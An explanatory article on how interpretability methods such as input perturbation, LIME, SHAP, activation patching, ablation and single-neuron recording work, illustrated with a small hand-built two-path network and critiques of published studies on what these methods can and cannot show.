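# What probing, ablation and perturbation can and cannot reveal about a neural network's reasoning

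## What is inside a trained network and what counts as explaining its output

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by multiplying and adding many numbers. An automatic procedure called training sets most of those numbers. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain why a trained network produces its outputs. Its basic methods are changing part of the input and watching the output (input perturbation), training a small classifier to read a property off the network's internal numbers (probing), and replacing one of the network's parts with an uninformative value and measuring what goes wrong (ablation). Describing these methods is much easier than determining what their results show about how the network arrived at its answer.

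Even the companies that build the largest networks do not fully understand them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September that every leading AI company now has a team to work out what its own models are doing. Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, told Axios that developers grow a model's behaviours more than they design them.

### Units, weights and training

The smallest component of a network is a unit, or neuron. Units sit in layers, with an input layer at one end, an output layer at the other and hidden layers in between. Each unit takes the numbers coming from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

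activation = ReLU(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

With weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 1, the inputs 3 and 4 give 6 − 4 + 1 = 3. The inputs 1 and 4 give −1, which ReLU turns into 0. A unit's activation is the number it outputs when the network processes a particular input. The weights stay fixed after training, but activations vary with the input.

Engineers choose a network's architecture, including how many units it has, how they connect and which function they apply. As *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) explains, an architecture defines a family of networks that differ only in their weights and biases. Training searches that family for the network with the lowest average error on the training data, starting from some initial weights and changing them step by step to reduce the error. In the models that OpenAI's *Understanding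 neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes, training adjusts billions of weights. The company designs the rules of training but not the resulting behaviour.

Anyone who has a trained network's weights can print them all and record every activation for any input. In this respect, the term "black box" is misleading. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) compares the box to the human mind as a behaviourist sees it, where the inputs and outputs are visible but the process between them is not. The behaviourist, however, had no way to look inside. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes a network as a complete causal graph that fully accounts for how any valid input becomes an output.

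Every value in a trained network can be read exactly, but the values don't show what they represent. Suppose a unit outputs 2.3 on one sentence and 0 on the next. Nobody can tell from these numbers whether the unit responds to French, sarcasm, commas, or something people have no word for. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses the view of the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who calls this problem representational opacity. A person has to infer what an implicit representation refers to, and often nobody knows how to make the inference. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) borrow a fair comparison from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. They compare a network to a compiled computer program, which has all its machine code and runs but has lost its variable names and the programmer's comments, though a network never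 had comments in the first place.

A second kind of opacity concerns how a network learned, as distinct from what it learned. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) credits this distinction to Boge. Researchers usually apply probing, ablation and perturbation after training has finished, so the results concern what the network learned.

### Inside a transformer

Most networks that people now want explained are language models, and nearly all of these use an architecture called the transformer. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each token position has its own residual stream, a running sum that starts with this list and accumulates the outputs of the transformer's components as it passes through the layers.

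Two kinds of component read from the stream and add to it. Attention heads move information from one token position to another. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over the tokens available to it and copies in a weighted blend of their information. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" again. A head can match the second "Aunt" with the first and copy information from the word that followed the first, which helps the model predict "Sally". The other components, multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), are blocks of the ordinary units described above. They work on each position separately, so in a language model a unit has one activation per token.

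Leaving aside a rescaling step, the whole arrangement comes down to addition:

stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the final stream as the original token's numbers plus everything the components in all the layers have added. Researchers can therefore isolate one component's contribution and study what it did. The contributions are not necessarily independent, though, because each component computes its own from whatever the earlier ones left in the stream.

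At the end, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. A formula then turns the logits into probabilities. Many experiments report a logit difference, which is the logit for one answer minus the logit for a rival answer. A difference of 2 means that the model gives the first answer about 7.4 times the probability of the second (e² ≈ 7.4), regardless of the other tokens' scores.

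Many neurons in a trained network are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. This makes it hard to explain the network by listing what each neuron stands for. Neurons may be polysemantic because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, an idea known as superposition. Researchers therefore also study combinations of activations and look for circuits, which are subsets of components and connections proposed as the cause of a behaviour.

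### Four questions

Say a chatbot refuses a request. "Why did it refuse?" can mean at least four things.

1. Does the refusal depend on this part of the request?
2. Is some property of the request, for instance that it is harmful, present in the activations?
3. Does the network use that information in producing the refusal?
4. By what steps does it get from the request to the refusal?

If changing one word of the input makes a network's refusal disappear, the refusal depends on that word. But this doesn't show how the network processed the word. Barez and colleagues make the same criticism of attribution methods, which score each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output.

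People most often confuse whether information is present in a network with whether the network uses it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with refusal in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If the activations at some layer predict very accurately whether the model will refuse, that supports the claim that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer may hold some other concept, such as a mention of weapons, that affects both these activations and the refusal by separate routes. Neuroscientists face the same problem. In *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point to recent work, mostly in mice, in which researchers could decode many kinds of information from neural activity across the brain, including in areas with no demonstrated role in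 the behaviour.

Showing that a network uses a piece of information doesn't show the steps by which it reaches an output. If altering the activations at a layer changes how often the model refuses, the layer matters under the conditions tested. There may be other routes to refusal that the experiment didn't test, and a new kind of prompt may trigger one of them. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka divide the field more coarsely, into explaining why a system gave an output and understanding how it works inside. That's a reasonable way to sort the literature, but it doesn't separate evidence that information is present in a network from evidence that the network uses it.

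One position in the philosophical literature is that a black box can prove reliable without anyone understanding its inner workings. The neuroscientist David Marr's example of a cash register shows how systems with the same outputs can work differently. A register adds numbers, but it might do so in decimal or binary, using gears or silicon. The difference hardly matters for a cash register, but it can matter for a network, because people test a network on only a tiny fraction of the inputs it will meet. Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical behaviour may rely on quite different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut. The case for examining a network's internals is therefore strongest when the tests least resemble real use.

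### Observing and intervening

Some experiments record a network as it runs, while others change something and run it again. Joshi and colleagues express the difference in notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with h standing for some activations and y for the output. Observation yields p(y | h), the probability of the output among cases where the activations have a certain value. Intervention yields p(y | do(h := h̃)), the probability of the output when the researcher sets the activations to the value h̃ and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The two can differ a great deal because whatever normally produces that value may also affect the output in other ways, and setting the value by hand breaks the link between that cause and the activations.

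The paper illustrates the limits of observation with two iron filings, only one of them magnetised. You can't tell which is which by looking at them or weighing them, so you need a magnet.

Pearl's scheme has a further rung, the counterfactual, which concerns what would have happened in a particular case. If the model complied with a prompt, for example, would a different activation have made it refuse that same prompt? Joshi and colleagues think claims of this sort are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Mueller is more optimistic because a network, unlike a patient in a clinical trial, can go through the same case again with one number changed. I think both have a point, because rerunning the network establishes what a particular edit would have done, but not whether the edit amounts to anything a person would describe as "recognising the harm".

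Neuroscientists developed most of these methods first. Hubel and Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex and found some that respond to edges. In the nineteenth century, Paul Broca and Karl Wernicke inferred what brain regions do from the abilities patients lost when those regions were damaged. Later researchers learned to stimulate or silence regions temporarily, using magnetic pulses in people and light in animals. According to *Methods matter*, a primer on such techniques, researchers typically first find activity that changes with a behaviour, then interfere with the region to see whether the behaviour suffers.

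Brains are poorly suited to ablation experiments. *A probabilistic map of motor and cognitive functions* describes how researchers used modern scans to re-examine the lesions Broca had described, and found that the damage was larger than he had reported and lay deeper towards the midline. In a network, a researcher can switch off exactly one unit, switch it back on, and repeat the experiment on a million inputs, but this control doesn't make the result easier to interpret.

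### Necessary and sufficient

*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* argues that lesion studies have kept their authority because they indicate that a part is necessary for a function. A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if restoring that component alone brings the behaviour back. To test sufficiency, a researcher runs the network on an input that does not produce the behaviour, inserts the component's activation from a run that did, and checks whether the behaviour appears. Replacing an activation with one from a different input is called activation patching.

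Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe necessity and sufficiency more carefully as "necessary to maintain" and "sufficient to restore", and stress that neither implies the other. If a component switches on only when both P and Q are on, each is necessary because removing either turns the component off, but neither is sufficient because restoring only one leaves it off. If the component instead switches on when at least one of P and Q is on, either is sufficient, but neither is necessary because the other keeps the component on when one is removed.

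Mueller uses an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and it shatters. It would have shattered even if only one of them had thrown. If a cause is something the effect would not have happened without, then neither rock broke the bottle, which can't be right. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Something similar can happen in a network when two neurons feed a third whose response levels off, so that either one alone drives it nearly as high as both together.

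In practice, effects also vary in size. Removing a component may lower a logit difference by a tenth or by half, so researchers have to decide how large a drop counts as failure. Mueller observes that they usually set a threshold, and the choice is often arbitrary. Their conclusions hold only for the inputs they tested.

### The two-path example

Mueller recommends that researchers build small shared models with redundancy designed into them, and use these to develop methods that can find it. The following network, the two-path example, is of that kind and small enough to work through by hand. Its inputs A and B are each 0 or 1. Three hidden units copy them:

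h1 = A, h2 = A, h3 = B

The next layer receives the sum s = h1 + h2. The unit h3 has an outgoing weight of zero, so it adds nothing. The output is

min(1, s) = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1)

A network of ReLU units can cap the sum s at 1 by computing the right-hand side. The sum is never negative here, and while it is at most 1, the second term is zero and the output is s. Above 1, both terms grow at the same rate, so their difference stays at 1. When A is 1, s is 2, and the output is ReLU(2) − ReLU(1) = 2 − 1 = 1. When A is 0, s is 0, and the output is ReLU(0) − ReLU(−1) = 0.

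| A | B | h1 | h2 | h3 | s | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A reaches the output along two paths, while B reaches h3 but goes no further. Because the wiring is known, anyone can check a method's results against it, much as Jonas and Kording did in 2017 when they tested neuroscience methods on a microprocessor. The example is exaggerated. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown strict overdetermination of this kind in a large language model, where several causes of one effect more often add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own.

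## Changing the input and watching the output

Input perturbation requires only the ability to run a network, not access to its weights or activations. It tests whether the output depends on a given part of the input, which is the first of the four questions about a refusal. Much of the difficulty is in deciding what to change that part to.

### Occlusion

A network that labels a photograph "dog" may be responding to the dog or to the lawn around it. To tell these apart, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered part of the image with a grey square and monitored the classifier's output, a method called occlusion. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes moving the square across the image in fixed steps and plotting the changes in the network's response as a heat map. If the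 score for "dog" falls sharply when the square covers the dog and barely changes when it covers the lawn, the network depends on the dog.

The heat map varies with the size of the square. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compared squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and recommended 35 as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. Covering some regions raised the score for "tiger cat", perhaps because those regions held evidence for a competing class.

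Occlusion gives the right answer on the two-path example. When A and B are both 1, the output is 1. Setting A to 0 lowers the output to 0, so A scores 1. Setting B to 0 leaves the output at 1, so B scores 0.

Removing inputs one at a time can miss the importance of redundant inputs. If a function needs at least one of P and Q and both are present, removing either one leaves the output unchanged, so both score zero even though the output depends on nothing else. The same could happen with a photograph of two dogs, because the network can still label the image "dog" when a square covers one of them.

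### LIME

Occlusion changes one region at a time. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, changes several parts at once and fits a simple formula to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier. It has four steps:

1. Divide the input x into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
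2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of parts removed, and record the network's output f(z) for each copy z. A list z′ of ones and zeros keeps track of which parts are present.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).
4. Find the linear formula g(z′) = w·z′ that minimises the weighted error Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², using at most K parts.

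The coefficients w are the explanation. A large positive coefficient for a word means that, among texts close to this one, those containing the word tend to get a higher score. The width σ sets how similar a text must be to count as close. The limit K keeps the explanation short enough to read.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages it had not seen in training. For one message, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, which its high accuracy hid. Input perturbation is most useful in cases like this, where people can see that a classifier will fail elsewhere without knowing how it works.

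The method can only give credit to the parts that someone has chosen. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of present and absent patches will explain why. The linear formula can also fit badly, and it cannot exactly fit even the function that needs at least one of P and Q. Another limitation is that the copies are random. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

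The two-path example has only four possible copies when A and B start at 1. The formula 1·A + 0·B matches the network's output on all four, whatever the weights.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are input features and the payoff is the network's output. Write v(S) for the output when only the features in the set S are present. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

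φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in output when i joins the set. The first is the fraction of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. In other words, imagine adding the features one by one in every possible order, note how much the output moves when i arrives, and take the average.

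With two features, each change has a weight of one half. The table compares occlusion with Shapley values for three functions. Both inputs are 1, and an absent input is set to 0.

| Function | Neither present | First only | Second only | Both | Occlusion scores | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-path example (A, B) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| At least one of P and Q | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
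| Both P and Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |

Shapley values correct the mistake that occlusion makes with redundant inputs, but they give the last two functions the same scores, even though removing P makes no difference to one and switches the other off. Occlusion is better for finding out what removing P would do.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gave the main argument for using Shapley values as explanations. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one method of explaining an output as a sum of feature scores has three properties. The scores and a base value add up to the output (local accuracy). A missing feature scores zero (missingness). If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, that feature's score does not fall (consistency). LIME's usual settings do not produce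 these scores. The theorem is sound, but it justifies using Shapley values only if those are the properties one needs.

Exact calculation is rarely feasible, since 30 features already have more than a billion subsets. Lundberg and Lee therefore introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a family of estimates. One version, Kernel SHAP, keeps LIME's regression but replaces its weights. A copy with k of M features present gets the weight

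(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. With four features, copies that keep one or three of them get a weight of 1/4, and copies that keep two get 1/8. With these weights, the regression yields Shapley values.

A network cannot run on half an input, so Lundberg and Lee define SHAP's v(S) as the average output given the features that are present. In the two-path example, suppose A is 1 in half the data and B always equals A. With neither input known, the average output is ½. Knowing that either input is 1 raises the average to 1, because the other must then be 1 too. A and B therefore get ¼ each, even though B does not affect the output.

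The usual shortcut is to treat features as independent and replace the missing ones with values from other examples. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, report that most implementations do this. B then correctly gets an attribution of zero, but the calculation runs the network on inputs that never occur in the data, such as A = 0 with B = 1.

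Even perfect scores would not show how the network works inside. A network that has h1 but not h2 or h3, and passes A straight to the output, gives the same output as the two-path example on every input. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP therefore score the two networks identically, and more queries would not distinguish them. Yet removing h1 would destroy one network's behaviour and leave the other's intact.

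### Filling the gap

Most networks can't process an input with a feature simply missing, so researchers remove a feature by replacing it with something else, such as a grey square over part of a photograph. A language model can accept a text with words deleted, but the result is often something nobody would write. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that common replacements such as zeros and random tokens are out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the network's training data. The change in output may then be due more to the strangeness of the input than to the loss of the feature.

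According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), a language model given an altered text may refuse to answer because the text is unnatural, change its answer because a comma is missing, or still predict a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word has been removed. In the last case, the explanation that identified those words as important may have been wrong, or the model may have used them when they were present and guessed when they were not.

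Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much depends on the replacement. Their example is the film review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", to which a model gives a positive score of 0.78. With no review at all, it gives 0.50. An explanation picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive" as the words that mattered. To test it, they keep these two words, do something to the rest, and calculate how much of the original signal survives:

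retention = (score with the chosen words − score with no text) / (score with the full text − score with no text)

Deleting the other words leaves "gorgeous seductive", which scores 0.72, so retention is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79. Replacing them with words from other reviews gives "gorgeous a seductive an", which scores 0.61, so retention for the same model, review and explanation is only 0.11 / 0.28 = 0.39.

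A retention figure means little without a comparison, since two random words might preserve just as much. So Basu and Chakraborty draw 50 random sets of words of the same size and count how many the explanation beats. An explanation no better than chance would beat about half of them. In the example, the win rate is 92% under deletion and 68% under infill, their name for the replacement method.

The test covered seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four tasks: judging the sentiment of short film reviews, judging the sentiment of long ones, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting news by topic. The explanations came from two attribution methods, one based on the weights that attention heads assign to each token and the other on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when the numbers representing a token change slightly. Each explanation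 kept the top 20% of tokens.

The largest reversal came from Llama 3.2 on the sentence task. Attention-based explanations won 86.4% of comparisons under deletion but only 42.6% under infill, which is worse than random. Gradient-based explanations were nearly unchanged, winning 83.7% under deletion and 83.4% under infill. Attention therefore did slightly better than gradients under deletion and much worse under infill.

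That was an extreme case. Switching the replacement method moved five of the 28 model-task combinations for attention across the 55% threshold that the paper uses for positive evidence. Infill is sometimes the more lenient test. On long reviews, most models had higher win rates under infill than under deletion, perhaps because deleting four-fifths of a long text damages it so badly.

In the deletion test, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method had win rates below 50%, which the paper classes as worse than random words. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients. In some short reviews, the gradient method gave its top score to "a" rather than to an adjective. The count makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because many of these explanations were uninformative rather than systematically wrong. Six of the 18 win rates were within three percentage points of 50%, and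 only two were below 40%.

Basu and Chakraborty recommend using at least two replacement methods and treating disagreement between them as uncertainty about the explanation. This is sensible, but the words infill borrows can carry hints about the answer, and the filter meant to catch such words did not cover the news task's vocabulary. Human judgement is no substitute for the test. On the sentence task, an explanation's win rate had almost no correlation with how closely it matched the words people had marked as important.

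### Training the network to cope with gaps

An early response to the replacement problem was to retrain the network. Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, called their version RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). They ranked pixels by an attribution method, removed the top fraction from every image in the dataset, trained a new network on the altered images, and measured its accuracy. They repeated the training five times for each setting. Because the new network was trained on images with gaps, a fall in accuracy should mean that the missing pixels carried information.

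*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to three well-known attribution methods, using a set of small photographs. Up to 70% of the pixels could be removed, highest-ranked first, before accuracy dropped, so a classifier evidently did not need the pixels that these methods ranked highest.

But retraining produces a different network, so ROAR tests which features matter in the dataset more than what one particular model does, as *GANMEX* (2020) observes. In the two-path example, B always equals A in the data, and the original network depends entirely on A. If A is removed and the network is retrained, it can learn to use B with no loss of accuracy, so A looks unimportant. Hooker and colleagues themselves noted that with fully redundant inputs, accuracy might not fall until all of them had been removed.

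The retrained network can also use the positions of missing pixels as clues, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) pointed out in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. For example, if an attribution method always marks the outline of a dog, removing the marked pixels leaves a dog-shaped hole. ROAR also seems to give better scores to blurry heat maps. In the 2021 experiment, smoothing one method's map improved its result to match those of the leading methods, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias of this kind.

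Madsen and colleagues built a language model, Steerling-8B, whose original training consisted of filling in blanks that replaced random tokens. Because the model has been trained on inputs with blanks, a token's importance can be measured as the answer's logit with the token present minus its logit with a blank in its place. The model's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

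This solves the problem of unfamiliar replacements, at least for models trained this way. It does not solve the problem of redundancy, since blanking one of two interchangeable words may still not change the output. This training also makes a model good at guessing blanked words, so if blanking a word has little effect, the word may not have mattered or the model may have guessed it.

### Recovery from corrupted inputs

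Models without such training can also work with missing information. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers with attention heads but no MLPs to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, using only intact sequences. They then overwrote some of the numbers, in one version with zeros, and checked whether the network still predicted the right continuation. The larger, ten-layer network stayed above 50% accuracy until about 40% of the numbers were corrupt.

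They used activation patching, replacing some of the activations from the corrupted run with those from a run on the intact sequence. In the first layer, patching a corrupted position affected the answer about 20 times as much as patching an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, the intact positions mattered more, and near the last layer almost the whole effect came from patching the final position, where the network makes its prediction. Five existing language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed broadly the same pattern when the researchers swapped or misspelled words in questions.

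Garg and Beck describe this as repair, but in the number task the network may simply infer the rule from the numbers left intact. Any two neighbouring numbers in 2, 4, 6, 8 are enough to show the rule, and the researchers never corrupted the last number shown. On either explanation, an unchanged output is poor evidence that the network ignored the altered part when it was intact, because the network may have used that part and relied on something else once it was altered.

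The network did not always recover, and its failures are relevant to linear explanations such as LIME. Garg and Beck gradually moved the network's activations from their intact values to their corrupted ones. A quarter of the way along, a linear prediction of the effect on the answer was accurate both for inputs the network went on to get right and for those it got wrong. At full corruption, the final-layer error of this kind of prediction, which is based on small changes, was six to eight times larger for the failures than for the successes.

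Further training on sequences with half the numbers corrupted made the small network much more tolerant of corruption. Its accuracy now fell to 50% only when corruption reached 90%, while its accuracy on intact sequences barely changed (99.7%, down from 99.9%). Two networks that perform almost identically on normal inputs can therefore produce very different results in a perturbation test.

### An impossibility theorem

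Better replacements and more careful sampling would not make attribution scores reliable for every use. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a large class of methods, the scores are unreliable for some of their most common uses. One is predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output, as when a rejected loan applicant wants to know if a higher income would help. Another is determining whether a feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray, affects the output at all.

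The theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores for an input x add up to f(x) minus the model's average output over a set of baseline inputs, such as the training data or a single all-black image. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, every feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Both properties hold for SHAP and for Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline to the input.

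The proof relies on the fact that a function's values at the input and the baseline don't determine how it behaves near the input. For a model f with one feature, an input at x = 0 and a single baseline at x = −1, completeness fixes the score at f(0) − f(−1). Two functions can both equal 0 at these points while one slopes upwards at x = 0 and the other slopes downwards. Both get a score of 0, but a small increase in the feature raises the output of the first and lowers the output of the second.

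The same construction can produce any score. The function stays unchanged near the input and is tilted further away until its average over the baseline gives the desired score. With several features, if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, linearity allows each score to be set separately. So for any two behaviours, one model can have the first near the input and another the second, while both have the same scores. Any rule that uses only the scores to decide between the behaviours must give the same answer for both models, so in the worst case it does no better than a coin toss.

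The theorem requires three conditions. The feature must vary continuously around the input, although Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof extends to features with more than a few distinct values. Some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood. And the class of possible models must include functions made of straight pieces, which ReLU networks can represent. The theorem does not cover the two-path example, because its inputs are on-off. But a similar failure appears in the table of Shapley values, where two functions of on-off inputs have identical scores and respond differently to the removal of P.

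The theorem describes the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested how often the scores mislead in practice, training ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They checked whether the scores predicted the effect of raising or lowering a feature, and whether they identified the features the output was sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, did much better on some of the tabular data but no better than guessing on images. These results suggest that the failures are not limited to contrived functions, although the networks were small by current standards.

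The theorem does not apply to linear models, where all these methods recover the model's behaviour exactly. The gradient reliably shows the effect of a small enough change to a feature, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients can still fail to do so because their scores depend on a distant baseline. The proof covers only the version of SHAP that fills in missing features as if features were independent. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the original version but have not proved it.

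Such mistakes can have practical consequences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' estimated survival. In general, a score of zero does not support that inference.

Their alternative is to define the question precisely and then put it to the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters within a certain range, sample n values from the range, run the model on each, and answer yes if any output moves by more than a threshold ε. This never raises a false alarm about a feature that has no effect. If the range has width δ and the output can change by at most L for each unit of the feature, the chance of detecting a feature that does matter is at least

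1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, a threshold of 0.01 and a range of 0.05, five queries give a 92% chance of detection. The number of queries needed rises steeply when features have to vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, need about 20,000 queries for a chance above 90%, and each further feature multiplies that number by about two and a half. This kind of search is infeasible for a whole image unless something else is known about the model.

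## Recording one neuron at a time

Two networks can respond identically to every change of input and still work differently inside, so researchers also look at the activations themselves. The oldest way is to record a single unit, as Hubel and Wiesel did in the visual cortex. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on a large dataset and record one unit's activation for every input or, in a language model, for every token.
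2. Sort the inputs by activation and read those at the top. These are the unit's top-activating examples.
3. Name a concept they share, such as "song titles".
4. Test the name on new inputs, some that fit it and some that don't, and check whether the unit tells them apart.

In the two-path example, this procedure labels h3 "detects B". The label passes every test because h3 copies B, even though h3 has no effect on the output. If B always equals A in the dataset, the recordings of h1 and h3 are identical, so they can't show which unit the network uses.

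### Class selectivity

When a network sorts inputs into classes, a simple index can measure how specialised a unit is. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted one from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μmax − μother) / (μmax + μother)

Here μmax is the unit's average activation on its preferred class, and μother is its average across the other classes. For units whose activation is never negative, the index runs from 0 (the same average for every class) to 1 (active for one class only). Suppose a unit averages 6 on photographs of dogs, 2 on cats, 1 on cars and 0 on boats. The average for the other three classes is 1, so its selectivity is (6 − 1) / (6 + 1) = 0.71.

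The selectivity index can be low for an informative unit. If a unit averages 4, 3, 2 and 1 on the four classes and hardly varies within each class, its activation identifies the class almost every time, yet its selectivity is only (4 − 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.33. The index can also be high for a poor detector. A unit that responds to only one dog in a hundred, and to nothing else, has a selectivity of 1.

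Morcos and colleagues found a similar mismatch in networks that classify small photographs. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, made units much less selective but increased the information each carried about the class. They also found that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to how much removing it harms the network's performance.

### The sentiment neuron

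In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) described the best-known single neuron in a language model. Their network, an older type than the transformer, read text one byte at a time and kept a running summary in 4,096 units. They trained it to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which reviews were positive.

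Afterwards they trained a simple classifier to judge sentiment from the 4,096 activations, with a penalty that favoured using few of them. One unit stood out. Its activations on film reviews formed two separate peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A single cut-off on this unit classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all the units.

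The small gap shows that the other units added little to this one, but they may have held much the same information. It therefore doesn't support Radford and colleagues' conclusion that this one number held almost everything the network had learned about sentiment. In the two-path example, h2 carries exactly the same signal as h1, so an observer who has recorded h1 learns nothing more from h2.

Besides recording the unit, the researchers fixed it at 1 or −1 while the network wrote reviews. The reviews were mostly positive at 1 and mostly negative at −1, though some of the negative ones still contained favourable sentences. This is much better evidence that the network used the unit than any list of top-activating examples.

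### Explanations written by GPT-4

Reading examples by hand is too slow for a network with hundreds of thousands of neurons. In 2023, OpenAI researchers automated the work in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. To score an explanation, GPT-4 used it to predict the neuron's activations on a set of texts, and the researchers calculated how well the predictions correlated with the real activations.

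More than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) report that about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, had high-scoring explanations. They tested a random sample of 300 of these explanations in two ways. They wrote sentences containing words that fitted the explanation to see whether the neuron responded, and they collected text that activated the neuron to see whether it fitted the explanation.

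On average, a neuron responded to 64% of the inputs that fitted its explanation (precision), and the explanation fitted 50% of the inputs that activated the neuron (recall). For example, a neuron with the explanation "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and also to a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Within this top group, GPT-4's score was almost unrelated to performance on the new test (a correlation of −0.1).

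A high score can hide such errors because it rests on only ten texts, five that strongly activate the neuron and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000", with the explanation "years 2000 and 2001". The mistake affects the score only if one of the random texts happens to contain "2001". If a fraction p of all texts does, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

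If p is one in a thousand, there is a 99.5% chance that no error in the explanation will be detected, even though half of its predictions are false.

The 2023 test was in some ways stricter than OpenAI's original claim, which was that the best explanations account for most of a neuron's strongest responses. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. Some explanations also failed because of their wording. For example, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" doesn't make clear whether a question mark should activate the neuron, and more than 30% of the explanations contained the vague phrase "related to".

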